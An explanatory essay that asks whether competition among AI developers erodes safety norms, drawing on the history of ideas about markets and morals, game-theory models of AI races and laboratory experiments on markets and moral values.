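# Does competition between AI developers erode safety norms? What research on markets and morals shows

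## How competition could change what companies consider acceptable

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Leaders of several of them say that the technology could do enormous harm and that rivalry makes it hard to be careful. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Economists and philosophers were arguing about whether competition lowers standards of conduct long before AI existed. Their arguments help distinguish the different things that "competition erodes safety" can mean.

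Suppose a developer has just finished training a model, and its safety team wants two more months to test whether the model could help someone shut down a power grid. A rival is about to launch a similar product. The developer can finish the tests and release after its rival, or cut them short and release now.

If people in the industry expect developers to finish such tests, they share a safety norm, which is a common expectation about the care a developer owes before training or releasing a model. A norm need not be written down or made law, but some developers have written theirs into a safety framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. A framework may include a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or deployment if the required safeguards are not ready. A company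 can rewrite such a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

An attack on the grid would cut power to people who neither bought nor sold the model. Economists call such harm an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. AI developers accept that the harm could be very large. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so most of an uninsurable loss would fall on other people, which gives the company less financial reason to prevent it. Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on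 AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to warn investors, but its limits reflect the same externality. The law makes a company list the losses its shareholders might bear, while people outside the transaction get no such document.

### Who the developers are and why they compete

The best-known developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind. Chinese companies compete with all of them.

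AI developers compete for revenue. According to a company filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, and the company had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity. To meet commitments that large, a company needs its next model to sell.

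A company also needs investors, who compare it with its rivals. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* described the two companies as racing each other to the stock market, just after a funding round had valued Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading of the prospectus, says Anthropic's third-quarter revenue then grew by "only" 45% over three months. The slowdown led executives to hold a briefing to calm major investors, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. A company's valuation also matters to its staff, since technology companies pay them partly in shares.

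Developers also want to be first because they hope to use AI to speed up AI research, which could turn a small lead into a large one. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to get this feedback loop working. A company that believes this would see two months of testing as a long delay.

### An old dispute about commerce and character

In the mid-eighteenth century, educated Europeans commonly believed that trade made people better. In *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1982) traced the history of this idea. Its most famous statement is by the French philosopher Montesquieu, who wrote in 1748 that wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle. Hirschman found that writers of the period said surprisingly little about how trade was supposed to have this effect. The most detailed account he found was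 in a commercial handbook by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. In Ricard's account, a merchant behaves well, or at least appears to, because a scandal would damage his credit. This concern for reputation works only as long as his lenders can find out what he has been doing.

Adam Smith proposed a different mechanism, in which workers become honest because they can earn a decent living, whatever their customers may think of them. In his lectures on "police", which then meant public order in general, he observed that Glasgow, where almost nobody kept more than one servant, had fewer capital crimes than Edinburgh, according to the text in AdamSmithWorks' *Part II*. He thought that dependence on a master corrupts people, while commerce and manufacturing bring independence and better wages, and with them "a general probity of manners".

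Montesquieu also had reservations about commerce. In the longer passage containing his famous line, reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Montesquieu thought that commerce improves manners and cures “the most destructive prejudices”*, he concedes that commercial laws "corrupt the purest morals" even as they polish barbarous ones. Later critics developed this concern. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels held that capitalism reduces love, family and patriotism to money. The American economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), likened the ideal man of business to the ideal delinquent, since both use other people for their own ends. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch made a more worrying argument, that markets are eroding the truthfulness and restraint they inherited from older societies and need to function.

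Hirschman complained that the two camps hardly ever answered each other. He also pointed out that the view that trade builds trust cannot hold for the textbook market, where large numbers of anonymous buyers and sellers never get to know one another. If trade does build trust, it does so between people who deal with each other repeatedly.

### Shleifer's argument: rivals can force a practice on people who dislike it

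In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, the economist Andrei Shleifer (2004) asked why practices that most people condemn spread anyway, rather than how markets affect character. He thought commentators were too quick to blame greed. He assumed that business owners value ethical conduct and, as with most things they value, choose more of it when they are rich and less when they are poor.

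One of his examples is child labour. To use invented figures, suppose a shoemaker sells 10,000 pairs a year at $10 each. With adult workers, each pair costs $9 to make, so he earns $10,000. With children, each would cost $8 and he would earn $20,000, but he dislikes the idea and can afford to refuse. Then his competitors hire children and the price drops to $9.10. Refusing still costs him $10,000 a year, but it now leaves him only $1,000 to live on. He may well give in, even though his opinion of child labour hasn't changed. If the price falls to $8.50, he loses money on every pair made by adults and has to hire children or close.

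An AI developer deciding whether to skip tests faces a similar problem to the shoemaker deciding whether to employ children. The difference is that refusing costs the shoemaker the same whatever his rivals do, while the developer's cost depends on its rivals. If it has no rival, waiting two months to finish testing only postpones some sales, but if a rival is about to launch, the developer may lose those customers for good. Competition therefore makes care more expensive as well as reducing the income to pay for it.

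Shleifer also expected moral pressure to work on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, which can charge extra for its name. Anthropic looks more like Nike than like the shoemaker. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. It can pay for two months of tests, so if it skips them, fear of losing the lead is a better explanation than thin margins.

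Shleifer doubted most of the usual remedies for unethical conduct under competition. Customers might eventually punish bad conduct, but in the short run they want cheaper products, and a firm that waits for them to change their minds may not survive. Moral appeals fail where nobody has money to spare. Regulation works better in principle, but he expected governments to fail to stop many practices that cut costs, especially where enforcement is weak. He also warned that conduct people condemn is not always harmful, since some poor families would go hungry without a child's wages. Similarly, an AI developer that drops a useless safety test breaks a norm without hurting anyone.

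Shleifer nonetheless concluded that competition is probably good for ethics in the long run. Competition drives growth, which makes people richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through governments that can enforce their laws. He also thought that people's moral views improve as they get richer. This argument is plausible for child labour but much less reassuring for AI, because it depends on having decades to get richer and repair the damage, and some of the harms that AI developers themselves describe would leave nobody able to repair it.

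He argues from examples and does not estimate how large the effect is, and other theorists have reached a different result. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) find that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge an act by its consequences. The exceptions are highly ethical suppliers and not-for-profits, whose standards competition may lower. These exceptions are important for AI because much of the worry is about developers that set out to be more careful than the rest.

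### Three routes to the same shortened test

Suppose the developer with the finished model cuts its testing from two months to two weeks. An outsider sees that it has a competitor and concludes that competition lowered its standard. Even if that is right, competition could have done so in three ways.

One is the incentive effect, in which competition worsens conduct by making care a greater disadvantage, without changing people's values. The executives are as worried about the power grid as before, but waiting now puts them at a disadvantage. If the rival postponed its launch, they would go back to the full two months. The remedy is to change the incentives, for instance with a rule that makes both companies wait or a penalty for rushing. Lecturing the executives about responsibility achieves little, since they already agree. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic takes roughly this position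 in its prospectus: it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but other measures to slow AI development have to cover the whole industry. A developer caught in an incentive effect would say this, but so would one that had stopped caring and wanted a respectable excuse.

The other possibility is value change, in which people come to care less about the harm itself. Suppose the developer has rushed several launches and nothing terrible has happened. New staff have never seen a two-month test, and longer-serving staff have begun to think such tests are excessive. If the rival now postponed its launch, the developer would still release after two weeks. Whether markets change people in this way is disputed even in laboratory research. Earlier experimenters attributed such an effect to trading, but *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) attributes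 it to repetition.

If competition has changed what people at a company value, removing the competitive pressure does not change their values back. The company needs people whose judgment the race has not shaped, such as independent evaluators with the power to delay a release. It also matters whose values guide the company's decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's seven co-founders will jointly control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and that a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. This gives the company some protection from impatient shareholders, but much less if the founders themselves come to see the risks differently, although the trust could in principle object.

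The last route is selection, in which careful actors lose market share or leave, so average conduct worsens even though no one changes their behavior. In this case, the developer finishes its two months of tests, but its customers sign with the rival in the meantime and its investors follow. A year later, the typical model on sale has had two weeks of testing. Shleifer's clearest example comes from countries where senior officials auction off government posts. Honest candidates cannot afford the price, because only someone who plans to take bribes will earn it back. The posts therefore fill with corrupt officials, even though no honest official has become corrupt.

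Something similar could happen to AI developers when they raise money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has a legal duty to weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects against those of its shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. A lower share price makes raising money more expensive, so a developer can buy less computing power. Customers can also move their business from one developer to another. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Within hours OpenAI had announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, Axios reported. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, and Anthropic's app rose sharply in the download charts over the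 following days, so it isn't clear that Anthropic lost overall. But a contract did move from the company with stricter terms to one whose terms OpenAI's critics consider looser, without either company having to change its mind.

If competition drives careful developers out of business, the remedy has to keep them in the market. They need customers who will pay for a tested model, investors who will wait, or a legal minimum that stops rivals from undercutting them. An agreement among the remaining developers comes too late if the careful ones have already gone. Moral pressure can backfire because it works best on developers that are already receptive to it. If campaigners persuade such a company to test for three months instead of two, it loses customers faster.

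## How a race shifts resources from safety to speed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Economists study this incentive with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They specify what each company wants and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no company would want to change on its own. What each company wants stays fixed in these models, so if safety falls when a rival enters, the cause must be incentives.

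### One prize and one winner

In the best-known model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

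A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Its score when a rival wins safely depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that trims its safety slightly gets a better chance of winning, which is worth more when enmity is high. In return it accepts extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, it would have won anyway only one time in n, so the more rivals it has, the less that extra risk weighs on it. The two effects balance when

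safety = maximum capability / (enmity × n),

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. Below that ceiling, doubling the number of teams halves safety, and halving enmity doubles it. A higher maximum capability also makes the race safer, because when teams differ greatly in skill, skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins.

Less obviously, the risk of disaster can also rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams at maximum enmity, and capability ranging from 0 to 2 (so that skill can matter twice as much as precautions), the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give no risk if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone's capability is public. With five teams, it is 60% if no team knows any capability and about 67% in the other two cases.

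Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because some teams learn that they have a reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning by careful work. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader can take every precaution if the runner-up is far behind, but it has to cut precautions if the runner-up is close. Public knowledge is usually worse than private knowledge because two strong teams are quite likely to be close in capability.

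This has exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, a race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be strong and so has less need to take risks. With enmity at 0.5 and capability ranging up to 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

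### A worked example

The following contest is an illustration simple enough to solve by hand, and its numbers are not estimates. Each of n firms has one unit of resources and puts x into speed and 1 − x into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed. The winner causes a catastrophe with probability x, so a firm that puts a fifth of its resources into speed has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth V, and every firm loses D in a catastrophe, whoever causes it.

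Suppose all the firms have chosen the same x, and one of them considers going slightly faster.

Its chance of winning is its own speed divided by the total, which is nx. A small increase in its own speed raises that chance at a rate of (n − 1)/(n²x). Winning is worth (1 − x)V, because the prize only pays out if nothing goes wrong. Taking the win from a rival doesn't change the danger, since the rival was running the same risk. The gain from a little more speed is therefore

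(n − 1)(1 − x)V / (n²x).

The cost is that the firm becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe if it wins, which happens one time in n. A catastrophe would cost it both the prize and D, so the cost of a little more speed is

(V + D) / n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost. Multiplying both by n²x gives

(n − 1)(1 − x)V = nx(V + D),

and solving for x gives

x = (n − 1)V / ((2n − 1)V + nD).

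| Cost of a catastrophe to each firm | Share spent on speed, two firms | Share spent on speed, five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (D = 0) | 1/3 (33%) | 4/9 (44%) |
| Same as the prize (D = V) | 1/5 (20%) | 2/7 (29%) |
| Ten times the prize (D = 10V) | 1/23 (4%) | 4/59 (7%) |

Because every firm chooses the same x, these figures are also the probability of a catastrophe. Shared harm reduces corner-cutting a great deal but never eliminates it. Each firm weighs D only for the one case in n where it wins, because otherwise the danger depends on another firm's precautions. If a firm thought its own choices had no effect on the danger, D would drop out of its calculation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race where this happens, because the catastrophe cancels out of each racer's decision.

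D also covers only the harm to the firms, so the formula leaves out the externality altogether.

The firms gain nothing as a group from the risk they take, because when they all choose the same x, each has a 1/n chance of winning whatever the value of x. With D equal to V, two firms expect to make 0.2V each in equilibrium, but they would make almost 0.5V each if both moved very slowly. A single firm would move very slowly without any agreement, since it has no rival. Adding a second firm therefore raises the probability of catastrophe from almost zero to 20%, while adding the next three raises it by only nine more percentage points in total.

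### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

With five firms and D equal to V, each firm wins safely one time in seven and suffers a catastrophe two times in seven, so it loses V/7 on average. A firm that drops out gives up its chance at the prize but still suffers any catastrophe that the others cause. If the others carry on as before, it loses 2V/7 on average. Each firm therefore does better by staying in, even though all of them would be better off if the race had never started.

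Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found the same trap in a fuller model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Their firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms share the industry's fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In the worked example with D equal to V, the critical number is three, at which each firm's expected payoff is exactly zero.

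Dziuda explained the result to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita added that companies in such a race might support regulation because shared limits would ease the pressure on them. By this reasoning, a developer can sincerely warn of disaster, ask for rules that bind the whole industry, and keep building as fast as it can.

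Giving every firm more money or computing power always brings AGI closer. But according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect on danger reverses once the number of firms passes the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms.

The worked example suggests a reason, if its firms also prefer good things sooner and bad things later. Below the critical size, the firms look forward to AGI and hurry partly because they are impatient. Extra resources shorten the wait, so they have less reason to hurry and can spend a larger share on safety. Above the critical size, the firms dread AGI and hold back partly to delay it. When every firm has more resources, AGI is coming soon whatever one firm does, so holding back achieves less and the firms have less reason to do it. A limit on computing power might therefore make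 a crowded race safer but a race between two firms more dangerous.

A firm can also improve matters by committing to go slowly, if its rivals believe it. Suppose one of two firms in the worked example, again with D equal to V, binds itself to spend 10% on speed instead of 20%. Its rival then does best by dropping to about 15%. The probability of a catastrophe falls from 20% to 13%. The committed firm's expected payoff rises from 0.20V to 0.22V, and its rival's rises to 0.38V.

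Once the rival has slowed down, however, the committed firm would do best to go back up to about 18%. The rival can foresee this, so it will slow down only if the promise is hard to break. This weakens a pause commitment that a company can rewrite. In addition, most of the benefit goes to the firm that promised nothing, so each firm would rather the other committed first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers. When one of them adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow down only part of the way. In this model, a single company's promise therefore reduces the industry's risk less than the same limit would if it bound everyone.

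### If several developers can win

The worked example and *Racing to the Precipice* both assume exactly one winner. So does *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report in which two countries choose whether to speed up by spending less on reducing risk. The report argues that *Racing to the Precipice* neglects why the racers invest in the first place, but it keeps the single winner. The single-winner assumption describes today's market poorly, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all sell advanced models. It is more plausible if AI starts to speed up AI research so much that a small lead becomes impossible to overcome.

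Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models a race in which every developer has a product to compete with and the least restrained developer determines the danger for everybody. A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival therefore becomes less competitive without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers settle at the same level of restraint, and the one most eager to win determines how low that level can go. If a small advantage is nearly certain to decide the contest, they abandon restraint altogether, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

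In Polborn's model, as in the others, a single developer would be safer than two. But Polborn finds that two can be the most dangerous number. As long as the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, adding more rivals makes developers less reckless, because a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. Polborn's model therefore differs from the others on the effect of a fourth or fifth rival. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but in Polborn's model, merging five developers into two could increase the danger.

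### If speed does not come out of the safety budget

In most of these models, a developer can go faster only by putting less into safety. A real company can also take resources from other parts of its business. In Gan's model, developers divide their computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research always gets 5%, so developers speed up by taking computing power away from customers.

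Racing is still dangerous in this model because the faster a developer moves, the less time it has to learn about safety before training each more powerful model. Three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe along the way. A shared limit on capability research would extend this period to 69 months and reduce the probability to about 4%. Making every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, would reduce it only to 54%, so a company could protect its safety budget and still reduce safety by moving faster.

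The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition in the model until racing developers went that fast. The model can therefore show what follows if real developers race at that speed, but it is not evidence that they would. In the model, if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition makes the assumed speed an equilibrium.

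Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, audits can reduce the risk by improving safety work, but they do not slow the race.

### If unsafe products cost their makers money

None of the models so far includes customers who punish a company for an unsafe product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) focuses on that punishment and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In one example, several travel agencies use chatbots built on the same AI model. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that makes its chatbot safer suffers less damage to its reputation and can win business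 from the others. Competing firms therefore generally invest more in safety than they would if they were trying to maximise the industry's total profit.

The travel agencies and the racing developers both want to take business from their rivals. The agencies invest in safety because an accident hurts the firm responsible. The developers cut safety because a catastrophe hurts everyone, while a delay hurts only the firm that delays. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. A company that supplies the underlying AI model, as AI developers often do, may also invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making the model safer. Tsoy's main analysis assumes a single supplier, so it doesn't show what happens when suppliers compete.

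The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that risky releases could damage a company's reputation enough to give it a stronger reason to prioritize safety than short-term competition suggests. It also said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, which leaves open how strongly the market punishes developers for such releases.

### If companies can wait and watch

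A company that is unsure whether its product is safe may prefer to let a rival find out first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied two firms that can either launch now or spend a period testing. The first to launch gains a larger market share, but its launch also shows the other firm whether the technology is dangerous.

When the technology is fairly likely to be safe, both firms may rush to launch too early. When it is more likely to be unsafe, one or both may hold back to learn from the other, even though they would make more money in total if both launched. When the risk is higher still, neither launches, and competition makes no difference. The chance to learn from a rival gives developers a selfish reason to be patient, but this assumes that a product found to be unsafe can be withdrawn with no further harm. That might be true of a chatbot that gives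 bad advice, but not of a model that had escaped its developer's control.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two firms can adjust their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what they expect of each other. Because the firms consider only the risk to their profits, they would treat a technology that mainly endangered outsiders as safe enough to race for.

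Firms' ability to react to each other also changes the effect of information. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing can count on its rival to see this and, when the risk is high enough, to stop too. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may keep developing until disaster strikes. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information about rivals instead increases the danger, because teams choose their precautions once and can use what they know of a rival's strength only to decide how much safety to give up. But even when each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped, Fudenberg and Koh found that two competitors push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

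## Laboratory tests of whether markets and competition lower moral standards

Models of AI races hold each company's values fixed, so they cannot show whether competition changes those values. Researchers have tried to test this kind of effect in experiments. They offer people money for allowing some harm, have some decide in a market and others decide alone, and compare what share of each group takes the money. People are assigned at random, so the two groups start with the same values on average. Economists have disagreed for more than a decade about what these comparisons show, and much of the debate stems from one experiment with laboratory mice.

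### Ten euros or a mouse

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, asked people in Bonn to choose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were healthy, but laboratories no longer needed them and would otherwise have killed them. The experimenters bought and cared for every mouse that a participant saved. Participants first watched a video of mice dying slowly in gas, so they knew how a mouse would die if they took the money.

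In one group, 124 people each decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die or give up the money and save it, and 46% took the money. The other groups traded, as Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes. In the bilateral market, the experimenters entrusted each seller with a mouse and paired the seller with one buyer. If the two agreed on a price of up to €20, the seller received that amount, the buyer kept the rest of the €20 and the mouse died. Otherwise, neither earned anything and the mouse lived. In this market, 72% of sellers were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. In the multilateral market, where seven buyers and nine sellers traded with one another, the share was 76%.

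Experimenters measure moral restraint by a person's reservation price, the lowest payment at which that person accepts a harmful outcome. Falk and Szech found much less restraint in the markets, where far more people were willing to accept the harm for €10 or less. The setting made little difference when the choice was about ordinary goods with no moral significance, so markets did not simply make people sell everything for less.

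They suggested that a market shows people what others consider acceptable and directs their attention to profit. Similarly, an AI developer that sees a competitor launch after two weeks of testing, with no one objecting, could come to regard two weeks as normal.

The conclusion that drew the most attention was that markets "erode" moral values. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) objected that this word implies a lasting change, which the experiment could not demonstrate. The experiment measured what people did while they were trading. Testing for a change in their values would require checking whether, after leaving the market, they still let mice die more readily than before they traded.

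### Objections to the comparison

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the experiment labeled its market and non-market conditions the wrong way round. A shopper who sees fair-trade chocolate at a higher price buys it or leaves it, without haggling. People deciding alone whether to give up €10 to save a mouse are in a similar position. On this view, they are the ones in a market, while bargaining in pairs is closer to a wage negotiation. If that is right, the experiment shows that people behave better in markets.

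*Institutions and morals*, the reply by Falk and Szech (2015), points out that a supermarket price emerges from many other people's transactions, so shoppers can infer from it something about what others accept. Participants could not infer this from the experimenters' €10. The dispute is partly about what counts as a "market", but for AI the definition matters less than the information available, and developers do see what their rivals release and when.

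Breyer and Weimann also preferred to compare the share of mice that died. People deciding alone let 45.9% of the mice die, and pairs in the bilateral market let 47.7% die. But in a pair, either person can save the mouse by refusing. If 45.9% of people will accept €10 to let a mouse die, both members of a random pair will accept about 21% of the time (0.459 × 0.459), and the share of mice that died in the bilateral market was more than twice that.

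Breyer and Weimann answered that a pair can also agree on an uneven split, such as €6 and €14, so the 21% is too low. That is true in principle, but Falk and Szech report that nearly all the bargains were at €10. They also note that traders killed 70% of the mice they could have killed in the multilateral market, where a seller can try another buyer if one refuses. Falk and Szech have the stronger argument on this point. Either trader in the bilateral market could save the mouse by refusing to trade, which hid the fact that each was less likely to save it than a person deciding alone.

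The most damaging objection was that the market and individual conditions differed in too many ways. People in the markets shared responsibility for the decision. They traded ten times, knowing that only one randomly chosen round would count, while people deciding alone chose once. The instructions were also worded differently. Econlib's *of mice and men* (2013) quotes those for the individual choice, which asked participants to pick one of two trivia quizzes.

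Falk and Szech replied that institutions can be compared even if they differ in several ways. Cars and bicycles differ in many ways, but someone can still find out which is faster by making the same journey in each. The analogy works if all the differences are between the vehicles themselves. It fails if the driver makes the journey ten times, the cyclist makes it once, and only the driver's fastest time counts. The mouse experiment had this problem because the reported figure for each seller was the lowest price in any of the ten rounds.

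### Falling prices in markets with and without harm

In the multilateral market, the price of a mouse fell from round to round, which Falk and Szech took as a further sign of moral decay. *Where to look for the morals in markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2019) tested this interpretation with 640 students in Innsbruck. Each trade let a buyer and a seller divide €21.40. Trades harmed nobody in half the markets, but in the other half each trade cancelled a UNICEF donation of the same amount, which would have protected 50 children against measles. Some markets had five buyers and five sellers, while others had a six-to-four split.

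With six sellers and four buyers, prices fell by about 50 cents a round in markets where trading did no harm and by only about 24 cents in markets where it did. With six buyers and four sellers, prices rose, even though every trade still deprived children of vaccines. The mouse market had nine sellers and seven buyers, so its price would probably have dropped even if nobody's morals had changed.

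People's scruples made them trade less often. Almost every possible trade took place in the harmless markets. In the harmful markets, the share fell to 67% when there were equal numbers of buyers and sellers, and about one participant in nine never traded.

With six buyers and four sellers, though, traders still completed 93% of the possible harmful trades. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance between the two sides. Each person on the scarcer side who refused to trade prevented about one trade a round. A refusal on the more crowded side prevented almost none, because somebody else was waiting to trade, which also gives people an excuse to stop refusing. A market can therefore cause nearly as much harm with many scrupulous traders as with none. If many developers are competing for the same customers, one developer's restraint may do little to reduce the total harm.

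### The retest with leprosy surgery

Bartling and colleagues repeated the bilateral experiment while controlling the number of rounds. Students in Zurich could earn up to 20 Swiss francs (CHF), but if they took the money, the experimenters would not donate the CHF 60 that pays for a leprosy patient's surgery in India.

In the market groups, two people had three minutes to agree on how to divide CHF 20. If they agreed, no donation was made for the surgery. Outside the market, one person said, for each possible division between themselves and a passive partner, whether they would accept it if that meant no donation for the surgery. The amount of money, the number of people who could receive it and the range of possible divisions were therefore the same in both settings. Some participants did this once. Others did it ten times, and one randomly chosen round counted.

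The researchers first repeated Falk and Szech's uneven comparison between people who chose once outside the market and people who traded ten times. Of those who chose once, 41.2% accepted CHF 10 or less, compared with 74.5% of the traders. This reproduced the original gap with a different harm in a different country. The researchers then looked at the groups that the mouse experiment had lacked.

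| Share accepting CHF 10 or less | One decision | Ten rounds, by each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, by each person's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the market | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| In the market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

The market made no statistically significant difference among people who decided once or among people who decided ten times, however the researchers summarised the ten rounds. The high and low figures differed by the number of rounds, so the market effect in the mouse experiment was probably due to repetition.

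One possible flaw is that a market can hide a low reservation price. Someone who would accept CHF 8 may be offered CHF 12 and so look more principled than they are. Bartling and colleagues checked for this by counting everyone who would accept any amount up to CHF 20, the most a bargain could yield. They again found no significant difference between the market and non-market groups.

The result has limits that matter for AI. With about 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the one-decision comparison is roughly 14 percentage points either way, so the retest could have missed a modest market effect, though it does rule out a pure market effect as large as the original 26-point gap. The Zurich design also covers only bargaining between two people. It leaves out the multilateral market, the only part of the mouse experiment in which sellers had rivals. Bartling and colleagues conclude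 that neither their data nor the mouse data show that markets in general erode morals, and that less is known about the question than people had thought. They do not claim that markets leave morals intact.

Merely describing a choice as a market transaction may affect how selfishly people choose. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, a 2024 experiment, presented the same selfish choice either in neutral words or as the sale of a "lemon", meaning a defective product. Asking people to choose as if they did not know which role they would be given changed the number of selfish choices by the same proportion under both descriptions, but by a larger absolute amount under the market one. Selfish choices must therefore have been more common when the task was described as a sale.

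### Why people gave in more often over ten rounds

Part of the effect of repetition comes from measuring each person by their lowest price, because someone who refuses the money nine times and takes it once is counted as having a low price. When the median price is used instead, 57% still accept CHF 10 or less, compared with 41% of people who chose once.

On average, people's standards stayed level across the rounds. Bartling and colleagues examined the 98 people who made ten decisions outside the market. About 40% of them named the same price every time, and these people were no more willing to take the money than people who chose once. The others varied their price, and many held to a higher standard in at least one round but not in others. In their least generous round, 89.5% of them would accept CHF 10 or less, compared with 42.1% in their most generous round.

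The low cost of refusing once may explain some of this. Only one of the ten rounds counted, so refusing once cost a tenth as much on average as it did for someone who made only one choice. A person who mainly wants to feel decent can refuse once and take the money in the other nine rounds.

Bartling and colleagues suggest moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel free to behave worse afterwards, but only as a possible explanation. The evidence for licensing is itself uncertain. Psychologists usually report the size of such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention call 0.2 small. *Licensing via Credentials*, a replication report, notes that earlier reviews put the effect at between 0.18 and 0.32. After correction for journals' preference for positive results, estimates ranged from 0.18 down to slightly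 below zero.

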